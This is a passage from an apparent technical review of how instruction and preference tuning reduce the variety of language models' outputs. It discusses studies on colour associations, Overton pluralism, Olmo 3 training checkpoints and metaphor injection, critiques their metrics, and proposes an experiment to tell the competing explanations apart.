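Some researchers want to use models in place of survey participants, which requires a model's responses to vary between simulated people as they do between real people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this with five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They created simulated people by raising the temperature or by starting each prompt with a different persona, an unrelated sentence or scrambled words.

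In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The score is the average of |I − P|/√2, where I is the distance between one person's two colours and P is the average distance between different people's colours. Real people scored 15.82, and no model reached this. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, a small drop compared with the human score.

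The published formula can't distinguish people with different associations from people who are guessing. Suppose half the people always choose one colour and the other half always choose another, 60 units away. I is 0 and P is 30, so the score is 21.2. If everyone instead picks between the two colours at random each time, I is either 0 or 60 and P is still 30, which also gives 21.2. This flaw may help explain why unrelated and scrambled text raised variety more than personas did.

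In the other task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. For people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. A few models without preference tuning reached the human level, and preference tuning lowered the estimate by 0.08 on average, though the Gemma pair did not follow this pattern. Unlike people, the models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

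The only true base model in the study, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both analyses. The remaining pairs compare instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned ones. The study supports a modest further loss of variety from preference tuning, but doesn't show how much the models had before any tuning.

### One long answer in place of several

A base model might answer a disputed question with "yes" in one sample and "no" in the next, while a tuned model explains both sides every time. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this difference accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity after tuning. They borrow two terms from a framework by Sorensen and colleagues (2024). Distributional pluralism means different views in different samples, and Overton pluralism means several views in one answer.

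Llama 2 7B and its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, each generated five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. On 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, the vocabulary overlap between two answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned one. By this measure, tuning reduced variety. But when GPT-4 classified each answer's position, most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the tuned model's presented both sides.

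Lake and colleagues then tested whether tuning had removed useful information, using 50 open questions such as who the greatest woman in history is. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of its content the tuned model's answer covered. The base answers with a lot of content missing from the tuned answers were mostly unhelpful, so the tuned answers seldom lacked anything useful.

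This is good evidence for factual questions and advice, where one answer can set out several possibilities, but it has limits even there. On the open questions, the tuned answers averaged 552 words and the base answers 149, so a user could read nearly four base answers in the time it takes to read one tuned answer. Five answers at a low temperature would also miss most of the base model's rare ideas. And if everyone receives the same balanced answer, a whole group of readers sees only the several views that each reader sees.

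The argument does not apply to creative work. Lake and colleagues excluded most writing tasks from the open questions. A tuned model can list four metaphors about time in one answer, but a poem usually has to keep to one image and a story to one plot, so a 550-word story does not include the plots of four shorter ones.

Their other experiment tested whether the base model could produce the tuned model's answers without further training. They gave it example answers and a summary of the tuned model's answer. On the open questions, the closest of five base outputs had a vocabulary overlap of 0.33 with the tuned answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two tuned answers. They conclude that tuning selects from what the base model can already write. But the summary contained much of the answer's content, and comparing the best of five outputs with an average favours the base model. The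 experiment shows that a base model can write in the tuned style when given the content, but not that it would produce the same content without the summary.

### Newer comparisons

Sumita and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models the same plain-text prompts, with no chat template, to remove one common confound. They drew ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarisation, stories and dialogue, using versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. They also built hybrid models by combining the tuned model's lower layers (those nearest the input) with the base model's remaining layers.

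As a hybrid took more layers from the tuned model, its variety of meaning generally moved from the base model's level towards the tuned model's. Nearly every hybrid had more variety of meaning than the tuned model, so the template alone does not explain the tuned model's lower variety. In many tasks, however, some hybrids used more varied wording than either parent. Sumita and colleagues did not measure quality on stories or dialogue, so poor text may account for some of the extra variety in those tasks.

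*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied Kirk and colleagues' diversity measures to Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B, starting from the base models. It compared SFT and five preference-tuning methods on a harder problem, in which a model trained on Reddit posts has to summarise news. According to a language-model judge, Llama's summaries beat the reference news summaries 36% of the time after SFT on Reddit posts alone, and 83% of the time after SFT on news summaries written by a larger model. But training on a larger model's outputs also caused mode collapse, so the loss of diversity depends on the source of the training answers as well as the tuning method.

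### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of metric. Scores for diversity of meaning usually fall after tuning, while scores for diversity of wording can rise or fall. Guo and colleagues found that tuned models used more varied words, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that preference tuning made wording less varied. Shypula and colleagues linked preference tuning to less varied wording in programs but more varied wording in stories.

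It matters just as much whether the outputs being compared respond to the same input or to different ones. The OPT model in the table above lost nearly all its variety when it summarised one post repeatedly and none when it summarised different posts. Guo and colleagues compared outputs for different inputs, so their results don't contradict a large loss among responses to the same input. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

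Tasks and prompts also affect the result. A tuned model can present several views in one answer about a disputed fact, but it can't combine several alternative poems into one. Researchers differ in how they treat a base model's off-task outputs, which inflate its diversity score. Discarding them, as West and Potts did with answers in the wrong format, makes the comparison fairer, but the score then doesn't show how often a user would get a usable output.

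How quality is judged can reverse the ranking and put the tuned model ahead, as it did when Shypula and colleagues gave no credit to invalid programs. Readers also preferred the tuned models in West and Potts's poetry contests, but ratings of originality favoured the base model.

| Metric family | Which usually scores higher | Evidence | Usual confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | Mixed | Tuned in Guo and colleagues, across prompts; SFT over preference-tuned in Kirk and colleagues | Length of the answers |
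| Embedding distance | Base | Sumita and colleagues; Shypula and colleagues, before adjusting for quality | Off-task text from the base model |
| Contradiction and entailment | Unclear | Large drop after preference tuning in OPT, none in LLaMA 7B | Wrong answers count as variety |
| Number of distinct ideas | Base | 8.13 against 2.58 in ten answers, in Wang and colleagues | Nonsense counts as a new idea |
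| Quality-adjusted diversity | Often tuned | Shypula and colleagues, most clearly for programs | Choice of minimum quality and of judge |
| Entropy and branching factor | Base | Yang and colleagues | Counts tokens, not ideas |
| Match to a known distribution | Base, for single numbers | West and Potts | Avoiding repeats makes sequences look even |
| Coverage of human text | Base | Le Bronnec and colleagues | Ignores how often each kind of text appears |
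| Novelty against earlier text | Mixed | Base in Lu and colleagues; tuned in Padmakumar and colleagues | Choice of corpus |
| Human ratings of single poems | Base for originality, tuned for preference | West and Potts | Contests reward the best poem, not the average |
| Range of views in one answer | Tuned | Lake and colleagues | Tuned answers are much longer |

Base models produce more varied meanings, more distinct ideas and more spread-out token probabilities than tuned models. This pattern appears in several model families, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one metric. The size of the difference is much less certain, because off-task text inflates several of these scores.

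### Closed frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions. The GPT-3 essays did come from closed models, but those models are years old.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) further tuned a closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, along with a Llama and a Gemma model. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group, and trained each copy to favour one side. After SFT on a small part of the training data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions. The shift was similarly strong on questions about work and family, topics left out of the training.

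With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. They mostly failed to recognise which option matched the instruction, and further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. The decline came later in free-form answers. NoveltyBench found that models can recover most of their missing variety if a user keeps asking for something different, but this may no longer work after enough one-sided training.

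The experiment shows that this kind of training narrows a closed model much as it narrows open ones. It did not measure how much OpenAI's own tuning had already narrowed GPT-4.1 mini, because that tuning came before the experiment. Dierking and colleagues also deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas companies combine many goals in theirs.

Some evidence suggests that the effect has the same direction in frontier models. Closed models repeat themselves more than people do on the tasks where researchers have compared them. The effect also persisted in larger models, within the range researchers could test. Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of diversity in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and in West and Potts's single-number test, the 70B models' answers were less evenly spread than those of the 8B models.

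The loss of diversity measured in an open model can't be assumed to be the same size in a closed one. Frontier companies don't fully publish their training recipes, may deliberately train for variety, and start from base models that may already have been trained on instruction data. Outsiders can measure how much a closed model repeats itself and compare that with people, but they can't tell what share of the repetition tuning caused. A company could provide that figure without releasing its base model if it published diversity and quality scores for the base and tuned versions on the same prompts.

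## Where in training variety is lost

Comparing a base model with its finished version cannot show which stage of tuning reduced variety. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage, so the stages can be compared. Two 2026 studies used these checkpoints and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Karouzos and colleagues link the loss of variety to the training data, while Fortier and colleagues argue that tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already had.

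### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, three came from Think, which reasons before answering, and three came from Instruct, which answers directly. Both Think and Instruct went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six were RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO.

The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They measured wording with EAD, meaning with embedding distance and the Vendi score, and contradiction with NLI. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

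| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The answers used to train Think in SFT came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the two models' answers were so alike that SFT removed most of Think's variety and left little for DPO to remove. Instruct had more variety left before DPO and lost more of it during DPO.

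The Instruct model's developers started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Variety fell by 62% in that first round of SFT, then recovered 24 percentage points when they trained the model on a second set of answers. This suggests that the data matter, because the same training method lowered variety with one dataset and raised it with the other. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because retraining a model that has already lost variety may work differently from training a base model.

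The recovery also varied by task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, embedding distance rose from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. On stories it rose only from 0.240 to 0.276, compared with 0.540 for the base model. By the end of tuning, Think and Instruct had similarly low variety, so the broader data affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost in the end.

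RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because its training changed the model less. That training did not reward good stories, and a language-model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models. The type of reward also made a difference. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

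On the story prompts, the finished Think model's outputs varied more in wording than the base model's, but less in meaning. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The base model's EAD may be low partly because it wrote long, repetitive texts. Sampling the base model at its recommended settings raised its EAD to 0.36, still less than half of Think's.

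### Fewer errors or narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, which is no loss to the user. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers. If A is the average distance between all of a model's answers to a prompt and C is the average distance between the correct ones, the share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is

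(C_base − C_tuned) / (A_base − A_tuned)

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. From the base model to the finished Instruct model, A fell from 0.349 to 0.154 and C from 0.333 to 0.155. The share is the drop in C divided by the drop in A, 0.178/0.195, or 91%. The table compares the published shares with those this formula gives for Instruct from the study's average distances.

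| Task | Published share | Calculated for Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP, short programs | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval, short programs | Under 10% | 10% |

The largest disagreement is on MBPP, where the two figures, 38% and 62%, add up to 100%. The published figure may therefore be the share of the loss due to fewer errors, mislabeled as the share due to narrowing. If so, most of the loss on MBPP was genuine narrowing.

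The HumanEval figure is also uncertain. C requires at least two correct answers to the same problem. In one of the study's tables, the base model solves only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its C would come from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest, while Instruct's would come from nearly all 164. But another table gives the base model a much higher accuracy. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models solved at least twice.

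A story has no correct answer, so the method cannot show whether the loss of variety in stories comes from dropping bad plots, good plots or both.

### What repetition costs in majority voting

Majority voting samples several solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 16 solutions raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the finished Think model's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

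Voting helped Think less partly because Think had only 7 points left to gain. But it also removed a smaller share of Think's errors, 6% compared with 55% for the base model. Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both solved about 49%. Voting raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were also about twice as far apart as Think's.

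Variety among correct solutions can't produce this gain directly, because voting counts only final answers, not the methods used to reach them. Voting works when wrong answers are scattered enough that the right answer is the most common one. Varied correct solutions probably indicate that the errors vary too. When a model usually makes the same mistake, voting can lower accuracy, as it did for the base model on TruthfulQA (from 10.0% to 8.6%).

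### Similarity after SFT

Fortier and colleagues measured tuned models at each training stage, sampling 50 answers to each of 100 Infinity-Chat prompts at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the average embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
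| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that answers are already alike after SFT and that the later stages make them only slightly more so. This describes Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3, since DPO reduced the average distance between answers by about 14% in the Olmo models but by about a third in the Tulu models. The smaller Tulu model's answers had a similarity score of 0.706 after SFT, but this is weak evidence of repetition because even answers with different ideas score about 0.70 with this embedder.

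The table does not include a base model, so it cannot show how much variety SFT removed. Decan included one and showed that most of OLMo-2's loss of variety occurred during SFT.

### Adding metaphors to the training data

Answers may be highly similar after SFT because SFT creates the repeated answers or because it brings out answers that the base model already favoured. To test this, Fortier and colleagues tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a small, controlled dataset. They combined 950 examples from LIMA, a collection of instructions and answers that contains no requests for metaphors, with 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a …".

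They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. None of the added metaphors used these topics or the images that the model went on to repeat. For most topics, the model still used one image clearly more often than any other. The added metaphors had taught the model a format, and the repeated images must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

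Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each of the five topics, using the model's favourite image in one version and an implausible food image in another, such as a sandwich for time or a cupcake for nostalgia. The table shows how often the original favourite appeared when they updated all the model's weights.

| Topic and favourite image | Nothing added | Favourite added | Food image added |
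|---|---|---|---|
| Time, river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia, photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Language, map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope, seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |
| Doubt, shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |

One example was enough to make the most common image more common on four of the five topics. The food images never appeared in the model's answers. In the main experiments, which trained only a small set of added weights, the sixth most common image reached just 1% to 12% after the researchers added an example of it.

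SFT data can introduce a preference, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify an existing one. In their own experiment, the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, even though the copies made up less than 1% of the training set. A dataset written by one or two teacher models could easily repeat the same image more often than that.

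The few unusual examples about food also lowered the favourite's average share from 43% to 26%, even though no answer used food. The conclusion leaves out this effect. The table doesn't show whether the other answers became more varied or moved to a new favourite.

Memorised examples can't explain all of the repetition in tuned models' answers, because these models give similar answers to many prompts that never appear in their tuning data.

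### Giving a base model an assistant's opening

Fortier and colleagues also looked for repetition in base models directly. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B with three kinds of prompt:

1. **Plain completion.** The model continues "Here is a metaphor about time: time is".
2. **Examples.** Three well-known metaphors on other topics come first.
3. **Assistant's opening.** "Sure! Happy to help." comes before the plain completion.

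With plain completion, Llama used varied images for time, including a rubber band and a worm, but with the assistant's opening, 87% of its metaphors used a river. Olmo 3 used a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Time was again an extreme case, as the most common image on the other four topics accounted for 16% to 56% of answers.

A base model can therefore be very repetitive before any tuning, but how often it repeats an image depends on the examples in the prompt. With one set of familiar examples, Llama compared time to a river in 82% of answers. With less conventional examples, that fell to 27%, and 26 other images made up most of the rest. Plain completions were also messier, and the program that extracted the images sometimes failed to identify them, which may have made these answers look more varied than they were.

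Tuning doesn't always preserve the base model's most common answer. The Olmo 3 base model usually used a thief, but the examples that Fortier and colleagues print from its three tuned checkpoints all use a river. If each answer still had an 85% chance of using a thief, all three would lack one only about 0.3% of the time. Three answers to a differently worded prompt are limited evidence, but the researchers also found that Llama's most common answers often changed between training stages.

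The preference for a river or thief may come partly from sources other than human writing. Olmo 3's pretraining includes instruction data, and recent web text contains many chatbot replies. Prompting a base model with the opening of an assistant's reply could therefore lead it to imitate earlier tuned models. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to become repetitive.

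### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two groups studied partly different questions. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety a user gets at each stage, while Fortier and colleagues asked where the repeated answers come from.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose a base model writes like an assistant in 5% of its answers and compares time to a river in 87% of those. In the other 95%, it writes like a poet, a student or a forum user, and makes the comparison in 20% of them. Overall, the comparison appears in about 23% of its answers. If tuning makes the model always write like an assistant, the share rises to 87%. Tuning would then have removed most of the variety without teaching the model anything new about time.

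Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT answers from more sources to remedy the loss of variety, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse SFT data would solve the problem directly. Four other experiments suggest that the SFT data have a large effect on variety.

An earlier study by Karouzos and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model as the metaphor experiments. After SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts and news, the average distance between summaries of the same text was 0.31. After training on a larger model's news summaries, it was only 0.07 to 0.08 for the methods that learn from a fixed dataset. The tuned models also used a template that begins "The article discusses" in about 10% of their summaries, close to the larger model's rate, while only 0.2% of human summaries used it. Models can therefore learn a repeated pattern from their training data,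 although this one concerns structure more than ideas.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, labelled stories by features such as location and genre and calculated the entropy of the labels. The more SFT examples a model trained on, and the more closely it fitted them, the less varied its stories were. The researchers then tried to shield the choice of subject from SFT:

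1. In pretraining, they put short notes on topic and contents before each document, so the model learned to write notes first.
2. In SFT, the model learned to turn notes into good answers, but did not learn which notes to write.

A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the usual tuned model and the base model. Writing notes before a story might itself add some variety, but the result is strong evidence that SFT normally teaches a model to choose from a narrow range of subjects.

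SFT can also make a model more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four small tuned models on people's answers to opinion surveys. Before this training, three of them typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Small datasets made the fourth model more repetitive at first, but with more than about 3,000 examples, the typical rate for all four was within 10% of the human rate. The surveys had fixed answer options, so this doesn't show that SFT could restore missing plots or metaphors.

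Training can reverse a preference as well as strengthen it. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained to favour one option adopted it even if they had leaned towards the other. However, the questions listed both options, which makes this much easier than teaching a model to come up with an unlisted answer, such as comparing time to a sandwich.

Together, these results suggest that pretraining makes some answers likely, and the tuning data determine how strongly the model concentrates on them and sometimes which one it favours. Tuning needs little data to shift probability between plausible answers, but it needs repetition to teach an implausible one.

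### Differences between the methods

Prompt format is the most serious difference between the two main studies. Karouzos and colleagues do not state which format they used for the base model. If the base model received plain text and the tuned models received chat templates, which also reduce variety, some of the 62% loss came from the format.

Their test of suppressed reasoning also suggests that format matters. Suppressing the reasoning doubled the distance between the finished Think model's summaries of a Reddit post from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This result contradicts their claim that removing the reasoning does not restore variety. The summaries also got worse, winning 13% of comparisons with the reference summaries, down from 38%, so some of the extra variety probably came from poor writing.

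The other differences matter less:

- **Temperature.** In the Olmo 3 study, the base model's average distance was 0.323 at 0.6 and 0.368 at its recommended settings, a small change beside the loss from tuning. Changing the temperature or top-p in the metaphor experiments almost never changed the favourite image.
- **Embedder.** The studies used different embedders, but both rely mainly on changes within their own results, and Fortier and colleagues also counted images directly.

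The choice of task limits how far the metaphor results apply. The injection experiments cover only five topics and one base model. A metaphor's main idea is often a single word, whereas a story depends on many choices, which SFT data might affect differently. None of the 15 tasks in the Olmo 3 study is specifically about writing metaphors, so neither study tests the other's explanation on the same prompts.

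### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would start with one base model and tune several copies on the same prompts, with the same number of examples and similar answer lengths and quality. Only the source of the answers would differ:

1. One teacher model writes every answer.
2. Ten unrelated models write equal shares.
3. Many people write one answer each.
4. The base model writes the answers, and the researchers select good ones without reducing the variety of ideas.

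Another copy would learn only the answer format, from tasks with one correct answer. The researchers would then ask every copy for metaphors, stories and advice on several dozen topics that do not appear in the tuning data. They would test the base model with plain completion and with an assistant's opening, and the tuned copies with and without a chat template. They should measure how many distinct ideas appear, how often each one appears, and how good the ideas are.

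If tuning mainly reveals preferences the base model already has, all the copies should favour the ideas that the base model gives after an assistant's opening, whoever wrote the tuning answers. If the tuning data are the main cause, the copy trained on one teacher's answers should be the most repetitive and favour the same ideas as that teacher, while the copies trained on answers from many people or from the base model should stay much more varied.

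Repeating the test with a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT would help show where the assistant's preferences come from. If an assistant's opening still produced mostly rivers and thieves, imitation of earlier chatbots could not be the reason.
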